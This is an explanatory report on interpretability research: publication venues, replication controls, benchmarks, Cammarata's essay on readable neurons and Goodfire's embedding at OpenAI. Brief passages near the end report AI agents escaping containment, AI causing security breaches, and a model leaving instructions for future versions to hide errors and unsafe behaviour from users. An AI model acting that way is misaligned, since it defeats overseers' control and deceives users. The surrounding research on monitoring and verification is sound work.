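Companies have a more direct way to publish applied work at conferences with an industry track, a separate part of the programme with its own reviewers. ACL's 2026 *Call for Papers* lists interpretability as a topic, among methods for deployed systems. Authors don't have to work for a company, but their system should have users outside the language-processing research community.

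Each paper must belong to one of three categories. A "deployed" paper describes a system already solving a real problem, and an "emerging" paper describes one its developers intend for real use. A "discovery" paper reports a finding people can act on, drawn from real data. The organisers give the example of analysing call-centre transcripts, finding that certain wording annoys customers, and training staff differently.

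That example is actionable in the everyday sense but isn't interpretability, because it explains customers and not a model. It would be interpretability if the company had a model that predicted which callers were about to leave, and researchers worked out which wording the model relied on. To meet Orgad and colleagues' standard for validation, the company would also have to change what staff said and measure whether fewer customers left. The model might only have learned that unhappy customers hear a lot of apologies, in which case banning apologies could make things worse.

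Reviewers judge the papers on novelty, technical quality, potential impact and clarity, and authors can respond to the reviews. The papers appear in a separate volume of the conference's proceedings, so they count as full publications, unlike workshop papers. This gives applied researchers some of the academic credit that Orgad and colleagues say they lack. The track also accepts negative results, which a company might otherwise have little reason to write up.

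ACL expects experiments to be reproducible but allows the data to be proprietary, so outsiders can often repeat the method but not the result. The Rakuten study would have fitted the "deployed" category well. Its most interesting finding was that SAE probes worked better than ordinary ones on real Japanese messages, but this depends on data that Rakuten can't release. A conference that insisted on public data would have excluded the study. Publishing with private data is better than not publishing, provided that readers treat the result as weaker evidence than one they could repeat.

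### Changes in topics, baselines and authorship

No published study has measured the effects of these venues. The calls for papers show what the organisers wanted, and the list of posters shows what they accepted, but neither shows what the researchers would have done without these venues.

Some evidence about topics comes from TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language systems that isn't specifically for interpretability. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classified all 144 papers in the workshop's proceedings. Explainability was a subject of five papers in 2021, two in 2025 and 13 of the 41 in 2026. The newer papers used SAEs, probes and steering. One of the researchers assigned the subjects from titles and abstracts, then reviewed the cases where two language models disagreed, so the exact numbers depend partly on judgement, but the rise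 from two to 13 is too large to be explained that way.

Mechanistic methods therefore spread to a venue with different organisers and a different purpose. The Actionable Interpretability workshop may have contributed, but so may cheaper tools, better open-weight models and general enthusiasm for SAEs. The rise also doesn't show whether the 13 papers were useful to anyone.

The organisers asked most clearly for comparisons with baselines, but this change is also the least documented. The idea predates the 2025 workshop, since AxBench had already compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Nanda's team and Goodfire's customers were also encouraging such comparisons. Moshkovitz and colleagues' collection would be a good starting point for measuring the workshop's effect, because all 617 papers appeared before the first workshop. Someone could count how many of them compared a method with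 prompting or fine-tuning, then do the same for papers from 2026. Even a large increase would not show which of these influences had caused it.

The new standard has at least reached teaching. Northeastern University, where Byron Wallace, who co-wrote the position paper, works, offered a course called *Actionable Interpretability* in spring 2026. The syllabus includes demographic bias in medical models and the use of interpretability to control and edit language models. It also includes a serious and well-known objection to the field, which is that people should build simpler models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

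The workshop's list of posters gives authors' names but not their employers, so it can't show whether companies' share of the work has grown. Some corporate researchers took part, including Nanda, who was an author of three of the 82 posters. The standard itself came mostly from universities, as ten of the position paper's 12 authors gave only academic affiliations. Of the other two, Ian Tenney works at Google DeepMind, and Fazl Barez listed a company called Martian as well as the University of Oxford. Most of the funding the authors acknowledged came from foundations and the US government, and one grant was connected to Samsung.

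Vendors therefore did not impose actionability on academics as a standard, but the two groups are becoming more closely connected. Tal Haklay, a workshop organiser and co-author of the position paper, was a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel when COLM accepted the workshop in May 2026. By mid-June, the updated page for the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) listed Haklay as a member of Goodfire's technical staff.

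## A conference track for repeating published results

In 2026 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, the workshop that language-processing researchers have run since 2018, added a Special Track on Reproducibility and Reliability in Interpretability Analyses to that year's meeting, scheduled for 28 October in Budapest alongside the EMNLP conference. They asked for evidence that earlier findings were true, whereas the organisers of the Actionable Interpretability workshop had asked researchers to show that their work was useful.

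BlackboxNLP's organisers called for papers of up to six pages, each repeating an established interpretability result and adding something to it, such as a statistical test of the size of the effect or the same experiment on a new model or dataset. They particularly wanted random baselines and effect sizes. For an associated challenge, they suggested checking a paper by strengthening its baselines, removing parts of its method to see which ones matter, trying other models or tasks, or changing its measure of success. They welcomed negative results and acknowledged that work this narrow often had nowhere to be published.

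### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The organisers worried that popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time indicated brain activity related to emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number and some came out positive by chance.

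Méloux and colleagues showed something similar with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave a copy of BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and trained a probe on the activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing. Even a random network turns the same word into much the same activations each time, so a probe can learn which ones go with "awful" and which with "wonderful", although the network has learned nothing about either word.

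SAEs have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open-weight language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of these models. One version was the model before training, and another replaced every trained weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A further control kept the trained weights but replaced the input for each token with fresh noise every time, so that no word had a consistent representation.

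They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each one. To score a description, they marked tokens in several passages and asked a language model to judge from the description which marks were in the right places. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model in 2023, and the scores did separate trained from random. A check that works on a small model can therefore fail on the larger ones that people want to understand.

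The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been correct, since many of these features responded to a single token, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features were becoming more abstract, but in the random models it didn't. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* reports another measure that separates trained from random models, the similarity between SAEs. SAEs trained on the real Pythia-70m resembled each other more than they resembled an SAE trained on a randomised copy.

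Researchers can turn a random-network control into a formal test by running the whole analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, then counting the number k of copies that score at least as well as the trained network. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, a result this good would occur with probability p = (k + 1) / (B + 1). With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Méloux and colleagues point out that this needn't take much compute, since nobody has to retrain the model. SAEs take more compute because each random copy needs its own.

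Passing the test rules out only one kind of mistake. A probe may still detect information that the network does not use, and several incompatible circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that changing only the random numbers from which an SAE starts training produces a partly different set of features, and that many features found in one set but not another are still easy to interpret. An SAE's features are therefore one possible description of a model's activations, and a customer who buys an analysis based on them has reason to ask whether a second SAE would support the same conclusion.

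### Patterns that disappear in other text

Some explanations fail even when the network has been trained, because they hold only for the text the researcher happened to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through an ordinary copy of BERT. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and a collection of novels. For each neuron they studied, the researchers read the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most.

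On Quora, neuron 221 appeared to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia samples, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

To check that they weren't imagining the patterns, the researchers mixed in sets of ten randomly chosen sentences, without telling the annotators which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets and in 14 per cent of the random ones. So the patterns were there, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four datasets. Random directions in the activations had patterns in 82 per cent of their sets, about the same as neurons.

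Bolukbasi and colleagues traced much of the illusion to the layout of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, whatever the direction means in other datasets. Some patterns did carry over between datasets, so the researchers recommended testing explanations on several datasets rather than abandoning them.

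This advice applies to Goodfire's work on reward hacking, in which researchers interpreted a direction by reading the internet passages that activated it most. Deriving the direction from code gave them some protection, but checking the interpretation against a second collection of text would take little extra work.

### A test of whether small models plan their rhymes

One submission to the BlackboxNLP track shows how much work a serious replication takes. In 2025, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed those features and added one for "green", the ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for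 a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the experiment on four open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using one consumer graphics card and publicly available tools similar to SAEs. In the first version of the test, the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word. Steering worked at a single position, as Anthropic had found, but that position was the end of the prompt. Random features also had their strongest effect there, but it was much weaker.

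The results also show why the track asks for effect sizes. In one of the seven combinations of model, tool and rhyme, steering made the target word 33,860 times as likely, but its probability reached only 0.9 per cent, too low to change much of what the model wrote. The probability was high enough to do so in only two of the seven combinations.

Jacopin then steered at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. In one version of the test with Gemma 2 2B, the added word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The poem's original rhyme became only slightly less common, falling from 220 lines without steering to 188 with it. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number ending in the new rhyme fell from 17 to zero. The total number ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but that count included lines that both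 began and ended with "around".

In the final test, which did not use features, Jacopin replaced all of the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line, which set up a different rhyme. The model's next line used that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance.

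These findings don't refute Anthropic's result. According to Jacopin, Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, and other researchers have found that planning becomes stronger with size. Jacopin also used a different search method, which favours features that directly produce a word over features that might represent a plan. The replacement test resolves the objection about search method, but only for Gemma, and it doesn't resolve the objection about size.

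Jacopin doesn't report whether the track accepted the paper, but the track's reviewers improved it. An earlier version used 20 lines for each condition, too few to detect an effect on less than about 40 per cent of lines, and concluded that the models improvise. After the reviewers objected, Jacopin generated 8,640 lines and claimed only to have found no plan. This larger experiment showed that steering changed only the start of the line.

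### MIB, a shared benchmark

Replications test one claim at a time, while *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing the methods that produce such claims. Several of its creators also organise BlackboxNLP. The benchmark uses four open-weight models and tasks such as two-digit arithmetic, school science questions, and completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Researchers can develop a method on public examples, but its final score comes from examples they can't see.

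The first part of MIB tests methods for finding circuits. The evaluators keep a proposed circuit, C, and replace the activations everywhere else with those from an altered version of the question. They then measure how strongly the model still prefers the correct answer, m, and calculate

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If f is 1, the circuit accounts for the whole preference. The evaluators repeat this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections upwards, and average the distance between f and 1. A perfect method would score 0, and randomly chosen circuits score about 0.7.

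The best method overall estimates the importance of every connection from gradients, which is much faster than disabling connections one by one. It scored between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the model and task. A method that looks for similar activations in connected components, without changing anything, scored between 0.22 and 0.83 and sometimes did worse than random circuits.

The second part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. In 17 + 25, for instance, a person carries a 1 from the units to the tens. If a method has found the features for that carried 1, replacing them with the corresponding features from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

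Distributed alignment search, which learns directions for a concept the researcher has specified in advance, did best. When the concept was the continent a city is on, it produced the predicted answer in 75 per cent of tests on Gemma 2, averaged over the layers. Selecting individual neurons did so in 66 per cent, and selecting SAE features in 64 per cent. SAEs were generally no better than neurons, which agrees with their poor results on AxBench. Every method scored poorly on the carried 1. The low scores could mean either that the models don't do addition that way or that they represent the carried 1 in a form these methods can't find.

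BlackboxNLP used MIB for a competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that only four teams entered, with ten methods between them. Some methods improved on the earlier results, one by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed from helpful to harmful between samples of the data. The small number of entrants suggests that having a common test doesn't ensure that researchers will use it.

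### Useful methods and true explanations

MIB and the replication track both test whether a claim about a model's internals is correct, while an applied track tests whether a method does a job better than a simple alternative. Orgad and colleagues argue that the second kind of test helps with the first, because a finding that works in practice is more likely to reflect the model than a quirk of the analysis. This is often true, but Jacopin's experiment is a counterexample. The method made the last line of a poem open with "around" 98 per cent of the time, which would be useful to someone who wanted that opening, but it would be wrong to conclude that the method had changed the model's plan for the line.

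An explanation can also be correct but have no practical use. Researchers have studied the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John in great detail, and MIB confirms that several methods can find circuits that reproduce the behaviour. But GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already completes such sentences correctly 92 per cent of the time, and customers don't need help with them.

Controls designed to test whether a finding is true can also save a customer money. Suppose a filter for personal data worked just as well on the activations of a randomised model. It would still be a good filter, and might well beat prompting. But the result would mean that the useful information was in the words themselves, so the customer could probably replace the model with a much smaller text classifier. Méloux and colleagues argue more generally that a benchmark of usefulness can mislead without such a control.

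### Who can repeat a company's result

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rhyming experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model and the tool used to find its features are private. Jacopin also had to guess the steering strength, which Anthropic hadn't published. Researchers can instead test whether the same claim holds in open-weight models. Pythia is especially useful because its weights from before training are also public. For larger models, BlackboxNLP suggested that entrants to its challenge use NDIF, the shared computing service.

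Outsiders can check some of Goodfire's work more fully than the rest. The company trained its hallucination probes on Gemma 3 12B, so another laboratory with enough computing power could attempt that experiment. The Rakuten and Alzheimer's studies used private data, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly, even though Rakuten's probes read a public model.

Companies also have little reason to have their researchers repeat a competitor's study. Doctoral students now have more reason to, since a short replication can become a workshop paper. AI agents may eventually do much of the work. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a trial in which AI systems were given the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the papers or their code, and had to design and run their own tests. The evaluation checked whether the systems invented results or used a smaller dataset than specified without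 saying so. If agents become reliable at this, access to models and data will matter more than the shortage of people willing to do replications.

Companies could run some of the controls themselves without giving anyone that access. For example, Goodfire could train Rakuten's probes on a randomised copy of Llama 3.1 8B and publish the score without releasing any customer messages.

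## A company blog post on readable neurons and how it was judged

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word web essay. Cammarata was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, and the essay argues that he and his former colleagues misread their best-known example of a muddled neuron. More broadly, he proposed as a working hypothesis that most neurons in modern models are readable, so researchers can study them directly instead of training an SAE first. Before Goodfire published a technical companion nearly four weeks later, two people at OpenAI had suggested that the essay might be historic, and several interpretability researchers had said that it changed little.

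### The neuron for cats and cars

The example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata went back to the old images to work out what single thing they might show, and his answer was a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen from the front at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

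The dobermann and the snail are the most useful of these examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people sometimes find patterns even in randomly chosen examples, so a description written after looking at the images that most activate a neuron proves little. But "V shape" also predicts which new images should not activate the neuron, and anyone can check that because the model is public. The description fits faces and car fronts more obviously than the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also reported. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is their common feature.

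*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing information about cars there to save space. This was the original example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, so the network wasn't storing anything. He also says he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

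His experiments are better evidence than either reinterpretation. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. This counts against the explanation that networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, which predicts that the smallest versions would mix them the most.

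This is strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. It is less informative about language models, for which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had provided separate evidence.

### Offshoots and poles

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one thing and then branches into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to Bengali text and to scrambled-looking strings from web addresses. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings and found "pr" words.

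An explanation this flexible needs strict tests, because a few reasonable steps can link almost any two ideas. The best test is to watch neurons during training. If the account is right, each new meaning should be closely related to one the neuron already had, and a neuron that picked up two unrelated meanings at once would be a counterexample. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. Even so, a developer using the "diy" neuron in a monitor would have to work out which of its meanings had activated it.

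His figures for language models count "poles", which have to do with how neurons in recent models work. Each of these neurons computes two numbers from its input, a gate g and a second number u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

If g is strongly negative, SiLU(g) is close to zero and the neuron is almost off. If g is strongly positive, the gate is open and a takes the sign of u, so a can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. The neuron then adds a × w to the activations that later layers take as input, where w is a direction fixed in training, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of w. The positive and negative ends of this range are the neuron's poles, and each can have a different function.

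Counting poles makes a model look tidier than counting neurons. A neuron with one job at its positive end and an unrelated job at its negative end counts as two clean poles, although a stricter reader would call it a mixed neuron. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and the two ends are independent, about 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each end.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3.

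In an audit of this kind, a person or an automated tool reads the text that activates a pole and judges whether it has a common theme. The tools make mistakes. One neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions as well because the tool had looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was often "boat". The judgement also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. The same neuron activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, and readers might disagree about whether these are part of the same function. In small samples that Cammarata had examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

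He didn't want readers to rely on a single score. He says he took the score out, but early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one, so he put it back with a long note about its weaknesses. News reports then repeated the score.

The older figures that reporters set beside it measured other things.

| Source | Model | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer language model | A human rater's score for the typical neuron, out of 14 | 0 |
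| Cammarata's OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026, reported by Hindustan Times | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

The model, the unit and the test all changed between the 1.7 per cent result and the 90 per cent result. The GPT-2 XL sample at least keeps the model the same. Its 70 per cent result, based on 500 neurons, has a margin of error of about four points, so newer models seem to account for only about 20 points of the rise. The rest comes from some combination of better tools and an easier test. The 2023 project tested whether a written description of each neuron could predict its activity. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if the description is too vague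 to predict when it will be active. Scoring new descriptions of the same 500 neurons by the 2023 method would separate the effect of better tools from that of an easier test.

The previous section's controls would help here too. Running the audit on a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights would show how much of the 90 per cent comes from lenient judging.

### Praise from OpenAI, and a cooler response from the field

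Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in science. Zvi's survey of the reaction quotes both. It also quotes Evžen Wybitul, who joked that half of his feed was OpenAI staff from outside interpretability greeting a second coming, and the other half was interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, saying the essay was fine. Gao had worked on SAEs at OpenAI, so the reaction divided specialists from non-specialists more than it divided companies.

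Ball was more careful in his longer piece, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, written within days of the essay. He warned that Cammarata could easily be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what follows. He was most interested in the suggestion that people had been looking for the wrong kind of meaning. Cammarata used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them as controlling what passes through the network.

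MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata the day after the essay attracted wide attention. A summary of its reporting, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), partly explains the excitement. Over the summer, the public had learned that AI agents from leading companies had broken out of their containment, often without the companies noticing. People badly wanted to hear that someone could see inside these systems. Cammarata told the magazine that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

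Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who had criticised the field at Goodfire and Anthropic's meeting, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. This contradicts Cammarata's 90 per cent less directly than it seems to, because knowing what a neuron usually responds to falls far short of knowing how thousands of neurons produce an answer. There is no agreed way to measure the latter, so Hilton's figure is no more precise than Cammarata's.

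Neel Nanda thought the work was interesting but not a significant update. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports that he also worried about completeness, giving the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when active with a neuron for socks.

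Some arithmetic supports Nanda's worry. Suppose researchers don't understand 3 per cent of poles, and an answer depends on 100 poles. If the gaps are scattered at random, the chance that researchers understand all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Cammarata's reply, in effect, is that the gaps won't stay scattered, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. That may be true, but researchers would have to understand far more of a large model to find out.

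Zvi took a middle position. He called the essay an important update about how language models work, but pointed out that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent was not a like-for-like comparison. He did not think it meant that anyone was about to solve interpretability, let alone alignment. His assessment was about right given what Goodfire had published by then.

### The papers that followed

On 10 November, Goodfire published the companion piece, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), with Cammarata among its five authors. It covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its tests are much more definite. When the team turned off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in one large group of neurons at every step, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. Weak activations are the most open to interpretation, so this result is a good reason to worry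 less about them.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. A language model that read only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, since a description such as "Colorado" rules out most random text. A harder test replaced the neuron's real activity with a word-by-word simulation based on the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could undo. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

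The companion's claims are more cautious than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but conclude that most have either one role or one that matters far more than the others. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally activates for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", so whether the neuron has one role or two depends on how strictly the reader defines a role.

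Another Goodfire team took up Hilton's and Nanda's concern about combinations. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, using 10 million prompts to find the groups and another 10 million to test them. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice was "essential", but without the six neurons it was "crucial". The predictions hardly changed when the team turned off all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that are active on nearly everything.

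Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, so a researcher who studied neurons one at a time would have missed most of what the group does. Groups like this explained the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers for 10.3 per cent of the test prompts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3 per cent. These percentages are much lower than the 90 per cent figure, but much closer to what people usually mean by understanding a model. The researchers say the unexplained prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that their method failed to find.

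No outside group appears to have repeated the Qwen3-32B audit. The closest thing to a replication is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they wrote in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published on 23 November 2026. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. It would seem polysemantic if judged only by what activated it. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

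This supports Cammarata's view with a different method, and from a different company. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is too small to matter much here.

The idea also had support before the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computation with as few active parts as SAE features do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a layer's computation, are effectively single neurons. The remaining features varied with the random numbers used to start training, but they included many readable concepts that no single neuron represented, which is a reason to keep using both neurons and transcoders.

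### What a company blog post allows

The essay's form would not have fit a conference's rules. ICML workshop papers, for example, are limited to eight pages. On a blog, Cammarata had room to tell the history of his mistake, show dozens of neurons and speculate openly. He could also publish when he was ready and correct the text two weeks later, when readers misunderstood it. Nanda, Potts and Hilton objected publicly under their own names, whereas conference reviewers are usually anonymous.

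The essay had reviewers before publication, but they could not reject it. They asked for a headline number. A conference reviewer would probably have asked for a definition of "one main job", fixed before counting began. Nanda made much the same complaint, but only after newspapers had published the number.

Publishing the argument before the methods also meant that people had to take sides without the evidence they needed. In mid-November, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) was still asking, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, which texts Goodfire had used. The question matters because a neuron that looks readable on ordinary prose may not look readable on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns the model has never seen, and safety researchers care most about unusual inputs. Shilov and colleagues report that their own study used mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia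 and mathematical text, none of which is the kind of text testingthewaters wanted to see.

Goodfire has released a fair amount of material. Readers can browse the retrained InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, and the companion has an atlas of neurons. Shilov and colleagues published their code and an interactive collection of the groups they found. The Qwen and Llama models are open-weight, so outsiders can test the claims about them.

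None of these habits began with start-ups. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website in 2023, and many independent researchers used LessWrong. Some of Anthropic's posts include a warning. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), for example, it asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. Cammarata attached a similar warning to his work, but many readers ignored it.

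A start-up like Goodfire has more to gain when readers ignore the label, because it benefits if people believe that interpretability is about to succeed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire. There is no evidence that this affected what Cammarata wrote or what OpenAI's staff said about it. But people who post their reactions online don't have to declare a financial interest, as journal authors normally do.

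### Curiosity on a company's payroll

Cammarata spent many months looking at neurons, including some in a 2014 image classifier that no customer uses. Nanda's team would have wanted a measurable task after two weeks. Zvi thought the essay read like the work of someone curious, and Goodfire also allows other work of this kind. It labels some of its publications "Fundamental Research", including *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, and others "Applied Research".

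The conclusion was not obviously convenient for the company either. Goodfire built Ember and Rakuten's filter on SAEs, and Cammarata was telling people they might not need SAEs. Anyone with a model's weights already has its neurons, at no extra cost. But he also wants AI agents to run enormous numbers of experiments on neurons, and Goodfire sells a product that does this kind of work.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap made an early attempt to test whether readable neurons are useful. They report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A host that already has a good probe therefore has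 little reason to replace it. Neurons would be more useful to someone facing a new kind of misuse with no labelled examples to train a probe on.

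## Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, a month after Cammarata's essay, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would place interpretability researchers inside the company. This gives Goodfire access to models that almost nobody outside OpenAI can study. The researchers would use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs, investigate unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment, which Goodfire calls model forensics. According to IT之家, they can use internal signals from training and will look for problems that ordinary monitoring may miss. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns as the work proceeds.

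The same announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also covers Transluce and two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, Apollo Research and METR. OpenAI calls these three and Goodfire "embedded assessors", outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access to its internal systems. It presents all four as independent, but Goodfire also hopes to sell its tools to AI developers.

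### What an investigator gains from a training run

If a finished model hides its mistakes from users, an outsider with the weights can demonstrate the behaviour and may find a direction in the activations that correlates with it. Someone inside the company can also use checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to find out when the behaviour began. The investigator tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the behaviour persists once it appears, about ten tests are enough to search 1,000 checkpoints. The investigator can then look at what the model was being trained on at that point.

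UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

Goodfire had already done similar work publicly. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit that builds open models, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's materials to study preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples, and then tested targeted fixes that kept the model's broader improvements.

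### An offer of more than $5 billion

OpenAI had considered a much closer relationship with Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial deal.

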